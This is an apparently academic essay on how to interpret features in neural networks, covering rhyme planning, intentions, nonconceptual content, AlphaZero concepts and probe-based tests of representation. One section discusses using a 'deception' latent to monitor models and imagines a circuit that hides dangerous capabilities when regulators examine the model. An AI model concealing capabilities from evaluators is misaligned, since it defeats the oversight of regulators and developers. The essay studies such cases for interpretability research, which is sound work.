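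In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual labels, based on the passages that activate a feature, with labels based on the tokens the feature promotes, for 12,160 latents and neurons in four models. To test a label against inputs, they had a language model write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that shouldn't, and compared the feature's activations on the two sets. To test it against outputs, they boosted the feature and two random ones separately, and asked another model which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label.

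On the output test, logit-lens labels for one group of Gemma 2 latents picked out the right texts 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels from activating passages and 33% for guessing. Labels from activating passages did better on the input test. For example, they passed 85.6% of the time for neurons in a Llama 3.1 chat model, compared with 71.2% for logit-lens labels. Labels that used both kinds of evidence usually did best.

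One feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither "business competition" nor "war" alone is a good label for it. Millikan's category seems to fit well, since the feature responds to a topic in the input and promotes a particular word in the output.

### A rhyme word chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and named some features according to what each leads the model to write. For example, when the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found features they labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin".

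The researchers also found features that promote a word well before the model writes it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the last word. When they inserted a direction for "green", the model wrote "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

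That evidence came from a small number of examples in one model whose weights are not public. Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines ending in each of ten rhymes and subtracted the average activation for one rhyme from the average for another. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token at the end of the first line. Steered models usually produced the new rhyme in the next line about as often as they had rhymed without steering. After a line ending in "wing", steering changed one Gemma 2 model's next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

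To test whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the line. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Similarly, when they steered the answer to a question from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart", the model more often wrote "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

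In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read the end of the first line account for much of the steering effect. Copying only those heads' steered activations into an unsteered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect in the four couplets examined. So some state carries the rhyme forward, and later parts of the network use it. These results don't settle whether that state represents a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit" or an instruction to end it with "rabbit".

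### Predicting the next token or producing it

The state affects the probabilities in the same way whether its content is descriptive or directive. Suppose a detective has to write down what a shopper will take before the shopper takes it. If the detective writes "butter" and the shopper takes margarine, the list is wrong. A base model, trained only to predict text, is in the same position. The text already exists, so the model's state can't have caused the next token. By Shea's criterion, the state's content is descriptive, because the state helped only by matching what was coming anyway. It is mistaken if it predicts "rabbit" and the poet wrote "habit".

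The evidence of planning is compatible with this. Someone who intends to end a line with "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead there, so a model that has guessed the rhyme will predict the middle of the line better. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models as well as in models with further training, as one would expect if the models had learned to forecast poets' plans.

When someone uses a base model to write, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's outputs can no longer be wrong by failing to match the next token in an existing text, because the program now uses them to choose that token. On a theory that determines content by a system's history, the outputs are still forecasts, but on Iwan Williams's theory of deployment functions, which determines content by what people use a system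 for, they have become instructions.

Training on preferences changes the history too. Suppose that 70% of poets end a certain line with "rabbit" and the rest end it with "habit". Let *p* be the model's probability for "rabbit", and let *z* be the amount by which the score for "rabbit" exceeds the score for "habit". Training on the poets' text brings *p* to 0.7, just as it settled the French unit's connection at two thirds. Now suppose instead that the model writes the lines itself and receives a reward of *A* for "rabbit" and *B* for "habit". With a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average change in *z* is proportional to

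*p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *B*).

If raters prefer "habit", *p* falls towards 0, whatever most poets write, though in practice it stops earlier because developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Training keeps or weakens the state according to what it leads the model to write, not whether it matches an existing text, and this makes the content directive by Shea's criterion.

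Error works differently for states that direct output. If the state specifies "rabbit" and the program happens to pick "habit", the output fails to fit the state. If the model writes "rabbit" and the raters dislike it, the output fits the state, but the instruction was bad. We can criticise such an instruction, as we can criticise a shopping list for including cigarettes, but neither can be false.

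States that preference training has shaped seem better understood as directives than as forecasts of what a helpful assistant would say. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer the goals of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that this inference then shapes what it writes as a person's intentions would. This seems right about base models. But a forecast needs something to be right or wrong about. A base model reading a poem can be wrong about the poet's next word, whereas nobody has already written a chatbot's answer, and although raters provide a standard for a good answer, that standard isn't an event to predict.

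Most chatbots, however, learn to predict existing text and example conversations before any training on their own answers. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Williams suggests that prediction-only training may produce states that direct output merely as a side effect, while training in which a model generates text may select states *for* directing it. He also notes that a model processes the whole prompt before it generates anything. If a "rabbit" feature is active while the model reads a user's poem, it isn't directing any output at that point, so the same feature may be descriptive in the prompt and directive in the reply.

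### When a cause of output would be an intention

Even a directive state needn't be an intention. Williams lists five typical marks of intentions, which he thinks a state can have to different degrees. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, commit the person to a course of action, and shape further planning.

Williams applies the list to the rhyme features and to function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2023. A function vector is an activation that seems to stand for a task. If a prompt gives pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", a function vector helps the model answer "up" with "down". Inserted while the model processes the single word "common", the same vector makes it answer "rare". Williams and Tim Bayne had already suggested in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that such vectors have the direction of fit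 of an intention. Function vectors are also abstract, since "give the opposite" doesn't specify a particular word. The rhyme features are active several words before the rhyme and influence the words in between, which is some evidence of planning.

The comparison with intention is weakest on commitment. Someone who intends to have lunch with a friend doesn't also intend to be on a plane at that time. But at the end of the carrot line, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them seemed to influence what followed. Williams concludes that the model's states bias it towards an outcome without settling on one. The choice of each token does settle something, because the model has to continue from the words already written. But that choice is partly random, whereas an intention is supposed to settle the matter for a reason.

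A state can cause output without being an intention. A constant that slightly raised the score of "the" everywhere would produce many uses of "the", but nobody would say that the model intended them. A better sign of intention is that a state leads to the same result by different means when circumstances change. To test for this, a researcher could fix the opening words of the second line so that the model can't reach "rabbit" in its usual way. If the state then makes the model choose other words that still lead to "rabbit", it is behaving like a goal, whereas a state that only raises the score of "rabbit" at the last position is a delayed cause of the word.

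Probes alone can't show whether a feature describes something or directs the model's output. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model finding its way across a grid, and decoded both a map of the grid and several steps of the route ahead. The map is presumably descriptive, but a probe would find the route equally well whether the underlying state predicted the model's moves or caused them.

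A model's reports about itself might provide further evidence. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models can use their memory of earlier intentions to tell words they produced from words that researchers put into their answers. This is close to Anscombe's test, since a mismatch is treated as an error in the words rather than in the earlier state. But Williams and colleagues cite a reply by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that Anthropic's broader results show only that models can notice an intervention, not that they can directly access its content.

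*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general method, which is to call a state a belief, a desire or an intention if it has exactly one of the sets of functions that define them. The paper argues that this method fails in paradigm cases because of "ecological worries", which presumably concern whether a state does the same thing in an experiment as in ordinary use.

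### What a "deception" unit could mean

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on passages about con artists, forged letters and unfaithful spouses, and labels it "deception". The latent could describe deception in the text or direct the model to deceive. The label and the passages that activate the latent fit both readings.

A company that used the latent as an alarm for deceptive answers would get very different results depending on whether its content is descriptive or directive. If 200 of 10,000 conversations discuss deception and 10 others contain a deceptive answer from the model, a latent with the descriptive content might be active in 190 of the 200 and 1 of the 10. The company would get 191 alarms, only one of them correct, and miss nine deceptive answers. Switching this latent off could make the model worse at recognising scams without making it more honest. Boosting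 it might, by analogy with "primary" and "school", make the model suspicious of the user, whereas boosting a latent with the directive content should make the model mislead her.

Andreas's point about inferred goals suggests that one latent could both describe input and direct output. For example, a latent might mean "the person speaking here is deceiving". In a user's message, or in a con artist's lines in a novel, it describes someone else. If the same latent is active while the model writes its own answer, the speaker is the model, and the latent may help cause the deception it describes. An alarm based on such a latent would need to account for whose words the model was processing.

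A directive state that leads to a false statement isn't enough for deception. Williams and colleagues point out that, on the standard definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. A model writing dialogue for a con artist has states that make it produce falsehoods, but the user who asked for the scene isn't deceived. Identifying deception therefore requires knowing whether the state is aimed at what the user will believe or only at what the next words will be.

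Developers should not necessarily remove every state that directs a model to withhold information. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits (connected parts of a network that carry out some task) that conceal information. The first hides dangerous capabilities when the model detects that regulators are examining it. The second suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells her to get emergency care. They argue that developers should target only the first, although an interpretability tool might flag all three as deceptive.

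## Features with no matching human concept and nonconceptual content

The labels so far, from "French" to "deception", have all been ordinary words. Researchers have few alternatives, but a network's training objective doesn't require its features to match them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe features as distinctions among inputs that a model learned because they improved its predictions, and expect that some won't correspond to human concepts.

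People sometimes call the content of such a feature alien or nonconceptual. They may mean that humans have no concept of what the feature tracks, or that the network represents something without having the concept of it. If a thermostat represents the temperature, as Chalmers thinks, it fits only the second description, because people have the concept of temperature and the thermostat doesn't. A system could fit only the first if it used a distinction that no person had yet learned to draw, and used it as flexibly as people use their own concepts.

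People can lack a word for a difference they can see. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers call both "blue" but can still see the difference. People may also be able to learn a concept that nobody has yet.

### Content without concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that perception gives people information about their surroundings before they apply any concepts to it. Thought differs because it must meet what he called the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to combine any property she has a concept of with any object she can think about. Someone who can think that the soup is hot and that the road is wet must also be able to think that the road is hot.

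If the French unit only makes French words more probable in the current passage, the network can't combine "French" with anything else, so by Evans's standard the unit's content is at most nonconceptual. It would be closer to a concept if the model used the same direction to represent that an earlier letter was in French, or that the reply shouldn't be in French. Adding two directions together, such as those for "kill" and "humans", isn't enough.

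Christopher Peacocke's best-known argument for nonconceptual content, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), concerns fineness of grain. We can tell apart far more shades of colour than we have colour concepts for, so the content of seeing a shade must be finer than those concepts can express. He proposed specifying such content by the ways of filling the space around the perceiver with surfaces and colours.

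A direction in a network seems well suited to this argument because its strength comes in degrees. Suppose a direction tracks how formal a passage is, and each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of "therefore" over "so" by 1.6. Going from 2.0 to 2.1 multiplies the odds by 1.6^0.1, or about 1.05. The later layers are then responding to a difference in formality too small for English to have words for. But if they responded only to whether the strength was above 2, the direction would represent just two degrees of formality on any theory that bases content on use.

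In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell answered arguments like Peacocke's by saying that someone looking at a shade can think "*that* shade", and that this concept is exactly as fine-grained as her experience. He added that she has the concept only if she can keep the shade in mind for at least a short time afterwards. Sean Kelly objected that people who can tell two shades apart side by side often can't pick out the one they saw a moment ago.

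A transformer may do better than people here, because attention can still access the vectors for earlier tokens. If a user asks for a reply "as formal as the letter above" and the model matches the strength of the letter's formality to within 0.1, a conceptualist such as McDowell could say that the model has a concept of *that* degree of formality. If the strength affects only the next word, the conceptualist would have to say that it has either no content or content of a lesser kind. McDowell's own claim was about people's experience, and he allowed scientists to attribute content to parts of the visual system, so he needn't deny that a unit has content.

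Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that "nonconceptual" can describe a state or its content. On the state view, a state is nonconceptual if something can be in it without having the concepts we would use to say what it represents. Its content could still be the same as that of an ordinary belief, so the French unit could represent exactly what a person believes when she believes that a passage is French. On the content view, the content itself is of a different kind and has no concepts as parts. The formality direction would then represent a point on a scale, which "quite formal" would only approximate.

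On the state view, nonconceptual content is very easy to find in networks, since single units don't possess concepts at all. The view is more informative when applied to the whole network, which might or might not have the relevant concept. On the content view, a good label for a graded direction might have to be a number or a graph. Chalmers allows for this when he says that a log of a system's thoughts may need new notation for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express.

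### Chess plans that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal states and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that don't match human ones.

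They assumed that a vector in the network's activation space can represent a concept. When AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another, there may be a concept that is more present in the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for a vector **v** that satisfies

**v** · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. Among the vectors that do, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that it would use few neurons. (If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

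Half of all directions satisfy the inequality from a single comparison. In two dimensions, if *z*⁺ − *z*⁻ is (2, −1) for one comparison and (−1, 2) for another, only the directions in a wedge of about 37° satisfy both inequalities. This is why Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones.

The researchers then kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another AI agent that lacked it improved faster at positions of that kind after seeing examples of it than after seeing examples of a random vector. A concept was novel if it involved information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They had run 17,184 positions through the network and found that, in two late layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games.

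In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue attacking Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say it's hard to label without oversimplifying.

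Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples like this one. With only four players and a before-and-after comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning a particular concept and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

This is good evidence that a network can contain useful distinctions that even the best human players hadn't drawn, but not that it contains concepts humans couldn't acquire. The teachability filter would remove anything the other agent couldn't learn, and the concepts that remained often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share them. The grandmasters learned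 from examples rather than a definition, but most people learn ordinary concepts such as "chair" the same way.

### Patterns in images that people can't see

An older result from image classifiers seems to concern features further from human concepts. Researchers had known for years that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make a classifier call a cat a dog. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) whether such changes exploit real regularities in the pictures.

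Ilyas et al. (2019) took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one slightly, so that a trained classifier assigned it to a category chosen at random. They then relabelled each picture with that category. To a person, the new training set would have looked mislabelled, with cats marked "dog" or "ship". A new network trained on it still classified about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they consistently relabelled each category as another, so that learning from the visible objects would lead to wrong answers, and the network still scored about 44%. It must have learned patterns for each category that people don't notice but that also occur in unaltered photographs of that category.

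Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, since a slight change to the picture can destroy them. Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the result leaves open whether they are properties that scientists could usefully study or artefacts of how deep networks process images. Artefacts can still be informative, as when the flare in a photograph, which isn't part of the scene, shows roughly where the sun was. The patterns might also reflect how people took and compressed the pictures in a particular collection, in which case they would carry information about dogs only within that collection.

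Whether the network's states have alien contents depends on the theory of content. On a theory like Neander's, a state that responds to one of these patterns represents the pattern, and humans probably have no concept for it. On a theory like Millikan's, the state represents a dog, because later layers use it to classify pictures as dogs and training kept it for that reason, so only the evidence for the dog is alien. The theories also disagree about the photograph of a cat that researchers altered by adding such a pattern. On Millikan's theory, the state misrepresents the cat as a dog, whereas on Neander's it correctly represents the added pattern.

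### What a model can put into words

A model may also represent things that it can't report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a way to measure this. The paper compares models with the brain as described by global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many processes can use it at once. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

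The method extends the logit lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation vector at one token would change the final vectors at that token and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ.

Multiplying *J*ₗ by the list of numbers for each vocabulary token gives a direction for that token. An activation's strength along that direction estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to write the token, now or later. The researchers then approximated each activation by a positively weighted sum of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. This verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

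The verbalizable part of the model's representations had most of the influence on what it reported. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and was about to name soccer, exchanging the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" made it name rugby. In another experiment, a vector for each of many concepts was extracted from prompts like "Tell me about elephants" and split into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, whereas swapping the remainder with equal strength did so in 5%.

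We shouldn't conclude that 90% of what the model represents lies beyond human concepts. Most of the vector for elephants lies in the remainder, and that part is presumably still about elephants. The remainder also includes information that people have words for, such as parts of speech. The basic method covers only concepts that the model writes as a single token, so it has no direction for a name that takes several tokens.

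Another experiment comes closer to nonconceptual content. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word should be a past-tense verb. When they asked only for the next word, the model got the tense right, but "past" never appeared among the top verbalizable tokens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The state that guided the choice of verb plainly carried information about tense in the first case too.

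States in the verbalizable part resemble concepts in Evans's sense, because the model can report them and use them in reasoning on many tasks. Whatever guided the choice of verb may be more like a perceptual state that nobody has yet put into words. But humans have a word for the past tense, and the model has the concept too, since it applies it when asked. So the experiment shows that the model used a distinction without applying the corresponding concept, not that it lacks the concept.

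### Identifying a representation before interpreting it

In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues proposed looking for representations without first deciding what those representations might mean. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. They compare the task to studying sperm whale calls, whose rhythm and ornamentation scientists can describe in detail without knowing what most of the calls are for.

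A candidate has to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can find it again across a range of contexts.
2. Changing it has consistent effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable results, although the structure itself is stable.

The proposal includes sensible controls, such as comparing each intervention with random directions of matched size and confirming effects on data not used to find the candidate. All the candidates the paper describes are hypothetical. One is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Expectation violated" roughly describes what these share, but a model might be tracking something more exact.

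One argument for expecting xeno-representations is that most interpretability methods start from human concepts, so finding human concepts in a model is weak evidence that it represents nothing else. This is a fair point, but models learn mostly from human writing, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce a large overlap between model representations and human concepts.

A second argument is mathematical. If a network's internal state can take infinitely many values, there are uncountably many sets of states but only countably many finite descriptions, so some sets have no description. In a real network the number of sets is finite but enormous. A single 8-bit activation has 256 possible values, and so 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible sets of values. Pierucci and colleagues grant that nearly all such sets are arbitrary and that the argument doesn't show which ones a trained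 network uses. A bigger problem seems to be that any candidate researchers can find again has a finite description, namely the procedure for finding it. So no xeno-representation that met the first condition could be among the sets that the argument shows to be indescribable.

The three conditions also seem too easy to satisfy. The length of an activation vector might satisfy all of them, because we can measure it anywhere, changing it alters how much later layers' additions count, and no label obviously fits it. Yet it may well represent nothing. Pierucci and colleagues could exclude it, since their definition of representation also requires a state to track some regularity, but this is hard to check when nobody can say what the regularity is.

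John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want machines to learn. In one demonstration, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, so that including the word in a request controlled the length of the answer. Another word made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these results show that the method can teach a model a human concept, but not yet that it can teach people a machine concept.

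A coined word works somewhat like McDowell's phrase "that shade". It lets someone refer to a distinction she can't define, as long as she can recognise it again. If she can't recognise it, she may still use the word to get a result from the model, as a patient can ask for a drug by name without knowing what it does.

### An alien content, several contents or none

Suppose a direction is strongly active on 50 of 1,000 passages, and the 50 include a tide table, two sonnets, a contract and some computer code. Ten people each propose a label, and none of the labels predicts the direction's activity on new text. The direction might represent something humans have no concept for. It might instead represent several ordinary things, as a polysemantic neuron seems to, or nothing.

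On an informational theory, a direction that responds to both sonnets and contracts has some content. A network's activations depend entirely on the text, so any unit whose activity varies carries information about the text. But this is also true of a network with random weights, where this kind of theory already seemed too permissive. Fodor's version also requires the direction's responses to other causes to depend on its response to one kind of cause. If the direction would still respond to sonnets after losing its response to contracts, and vice versa, then on Fodor's theory it has no single content.

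Functional-role theories can quite easily account for contents that match no human concept. Someone could learn the rules of inference that Harman gives for "and" without having a word for it. If our direction has the same effect on later layers whichever passage activates it, that effect is part of a role, even if no human concept has the same role. If its effect when a sonnet activates it is unrelated to its effect when a contract does, the direction more likely has two contents or none.

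Structural theories have the most trouble with such features. To avoid Newman's problem, they largely rely on relations we already recognise, such as distance, but here the relation is supposed to be one that nobody recognises. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model that places a Bach cadence nearer to a certain proof strategy than to another piece of music. This nearness would be a fact about the model's representational vehicles. To show that it corresponds to a relation between cadences and proofs, and that this correspondence improves the model's performance, a researcher would first have to say what that relation is.

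On a teleosemantic theory, a direction's content depends on the condition that explains why training kept it, and such a condition can exist whether or not anyone can state it. Suppose that removing the direction raises the loss by 0.2 nats on each of the 50 passages, or 10 nats in total per 1,000 passages. This is some evidence of such a condition, but the increase could also come from 50 memorised continuations with nothing in common. If removing the direction raises the loss by about as much on 1,000 new passages, memorisation can't explain the increase. Schut and colleagues' teachability filter is similar, since it tests whether examples help another learner on positions it hasn't seen. A direction with two or three useful contents could pass either test.

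On Williams's account of deployment functions, a direction can also have a content that nobody has thought of, as his example of Roman concrete suggests, provided that the direction contributes to something people use the model for.

If content is a gloss, as Egan holds, then a feature hardly has content when nobody can state what that content is. The direction would be a vehicle with known causes and effects, and coining a word for it would give it content rather than reveal content it already had. AlphaZero makes this harder to accept, because the grandmasters seem to have learned something that was in the network before anyone had a gloss for it. Egan could reply that they learned which plans win, which was already a fact about chess.

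## Turning the theories into experiments

Someone who thinks that AlphaZero represented its plans before anybody could describe them can still agree with Egan about which experiments are worth running. Harding relies on agreement of this kind. She doesn't propose a new theory of content, but takes three conditions that philosophers with different theories accept and turns each into a test. A pattern of activations (the vectors for all the inputs in a task) represents a property *Z* if:

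1. the pattern carries information about *Z*;
2. the network uses that information to perform the task;
3. an activation vector in the pattern could misrepresent *Z* for some input.

A task here is a set of inputs and a measure of output quality, such as the loss. Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition. Her tests are ideals that real experiments approximate to different degrees.

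### Testing for information

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe *g* that turns an activation vector *h* into probabilities for the values of *Z*. On new inputs, the probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once one knows *h*. So

I(*Z*;*h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − average loss of *g*.

In the sample of 1,000 passages, the uncertainty about French was 0.469 bits. If a probe on the whole activation vector has an average loss of 0.05 bits, the vectors carry at least 0.419 bits about French. A loss of 0.4 bits would show only that they carry at least 0.069 bits. A better probe might find more, so a poor result is weak evidence that the information is missing.

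Harding also takes success on new inputs to show that a correlation is more than a coincidence, as Shea requires for a system to exploit it. Such success rules out flukes, but it doesn't rule out a correlation with another property that accompanies *Z* in both the training and test passages.

Both labels for the French unit also fail Li and colleagues' test for a learned world model, because a linear classifier that sees only which tokens occur in a passage could detect accented letters almost without error, and French nearly as well. Decoding either property from the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network computes anything beyond which tokens are present.

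Easily decoded information may also be irrelevant to what a system is doing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A linear probe might be able to read detailed information about the texture of the walls from the rat's brain, but that information would matter only if the rat had to find a good place to climb out.

### Taking the information away

If a network uses the information that an activation carries about *Z*, such as whether the text is French, then removing that information and leaving everything else alone should make the output worse. We know exactly what arithmetic the later layers do, but not how they extract this information from the activation, so we can't check directly whether an intervention has made it unavailable to them.

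Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. Only successful probes qualify, and only those that read the vector in a way the later layers plausibly could. She suggests that they should be linear, and that a probe shouldn't count if a smaller one of the same kind does at least as well. Let *a* be an intervention that replaces *h* with *a*(*h*). It meets the *ablate* condition for *Z* if

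H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

for every successful stand-in probe *g*, which means that every such probe becomes less certain about *Z*. It must also meet the *control* condition. For every other property *Y*, and every successful stand-in probe *g*ʸ for that property,

D(*g*ʸ(*h*) ‖ *g*ʸ(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In other words, the probes for everything else should go on predicting what they predicted before.

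The network uses the information about *Z* if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse *in an expected way*. Harding credits a referee with an example that shows why the output must worsen in an expected way. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. An intervention that hides whether the subject is singular should leave the two words at about 50% each. If the model instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its prediction is worse, but it still treats the subject as singular.

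A researcher who looked only for a large drop in performance would take the second result, which is useless, for the better evidence. If the next word is "is", the loss rises from 0.01 nats to 0.69 in the first case and to more than 4.6 in the second, because "is" now has a probability of less than 1%. Harding treats an unexpected drop in performance as a sign that the intervention failed the control condition and changed some other property, presumably tense here. She therefore recommends including inputs on which *Z* makes no difference, since a good intervention should have no effect on them.

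Iterative null-space projection, which Elazar and colleagues used to remove the directions that linear probes relied on in BERT's vectors, does badly by these standards. Harding objects that the method considers only linear probes and does nothing to protect other properties. Its inventors showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover the targeted property afterwards.

A small example shows why the second complaint matters. Suppose that a French probe reads the direction (1, 0), an accent probe reads (0.8, 0.6), and a passage has the vector (3, 1). Its French score is 3, and its accent score is

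0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

Projection sets the first number to 0, leaving (0, 1). This lowers the French score to 0, as intended, but it also lowers the accent score from 3 to 0.6. If the model then does worse, we can't tell which drop caused it. Moving the vector to (1.8, 2.6) instead lowers the French score to 1.8 and keeps the accent score at 3. For a standard linear probe, the probability of French then falls from 0.95 to 0.86. This satisfies the ablate condition, which requires only that the probe become less certain, whereas projection lowers the probability to 0.5, where the probe is least certain. Harding still thinks the method can give a rough answer.

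She proposes building the control into the search for an intervention. Starting from *h*, a researcher changes the vector in small steps to a new vector *h*′ that reduces

L(target, *g*(*h*′)) + Σ λʸ L(*g*ʸ(*h*), *g*ʸ(*h*′)),

where L is the cross-entropy loss and the sum runs over the other properties. The first term pushes the French probe towards a chosen answer. The others penalise any change in the probes for accents, topic and so on, and each λʸ sets how much that property matters.

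### Correcting an error

The same tools give a test for misrepresentation. An intervention meets the *modify* condition for a chosen answer *q* if it moves every successful stand-in probe towards *q*:

D(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < D(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*)).

Harding calls an intervention *correct* if *q* is the truth about the input and the intervention also meets the control condition. Suppose a probe gives a Spanish recipe a probability of 0.9 of being French. The recipe isn't French, so the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. An intervention that lowers the probability to 0.2 reduces the divergence to 0.22 nats.

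An activation misrepresents a property if correcting the activation improves the output in an expected way. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If she is right, changing the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

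Copying in an activation from another input is an easier way to change what a network represents, but it assumes that the network represented the other input correctly. The experiment shows what happens if the network treats the original input as it treated the other one, which may not be the same as representing the original input correctly.

Yetman accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third. Consider a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Since a mostly inaccurate representation can lead to reliable success, Yetman argues, misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself and doesn't belong among the criteria. (Yetman also mentions knowledge, which is representational although nobody can know something false.)

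Harding's third condition seems to survive this, because it requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the map could have been wrong about the highways. Her test for actual misrepresentations is more vulnerable. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve the driver's journey, so the test doesn't count them as misrepresented. It also finds no error if the French unit fires on a Spanish recipe but twenty other units outweigh it, because switching the unit off changes nothing. The test is therefore good for finding errors that matter to a task, but poor for counting all the errors a unit makes.

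The test also favours some theories of content over others. An activation can go wrong because the earlier layers malfunction or because the inputs are no longer the kind the network was trained on. Harding notes that theorists like Neander usually deny that the second case is misrepresentation.

### Conditions that experiments can only approximate

Nobody can check an intervention against every stand-in probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. She also describes a method (Tucker et al., 2022) that blanks out a random part of the activation vector at each step of a probe's training. The probe then has to learn all the places where the vector holds the information, not just the easiest one to read.

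Experimenters also can't control for every other property. Probes take little compute, so Harding recommends controlling for many properties, including at least those that appear in rival explanations. The uncontrolled properties will still shift a little, and a random change of the same size shows how much shift to expect from any intervention.

The French unit is a harder case because its activation is one number. Any change that makes it better evidence of French also makes it better evidence of accents, so no intervention on the unit alone can change how well it indicates one while holding the other fixed. Harding suggests choosing inputs that have one property but not the other, or accepting that, if a researcher can't change either property without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents.

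Interventions in early layers are also hard to interpret because much can happen before the output. A later layer may compensate for the change, or the altered vector may be so unusual that the network behaves strangely. Harding suggests using the logit lens to read a prediction off each later layer in turn, and judging the intervention first by its effect on the next layer.

Removing a state that a network uses can have little effect if another state compensates. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen together, where preventing either one would not have saved it. In a network, a researcher can rerun the same input with each state removed separately and then with both removed. Suppose that removing the French unit raises the loss by 0.01 nats, removing a second French detector also raises it by 0.01, and removing both raises it by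 0.40. The network was using both, and each compensated for the removal of the other.

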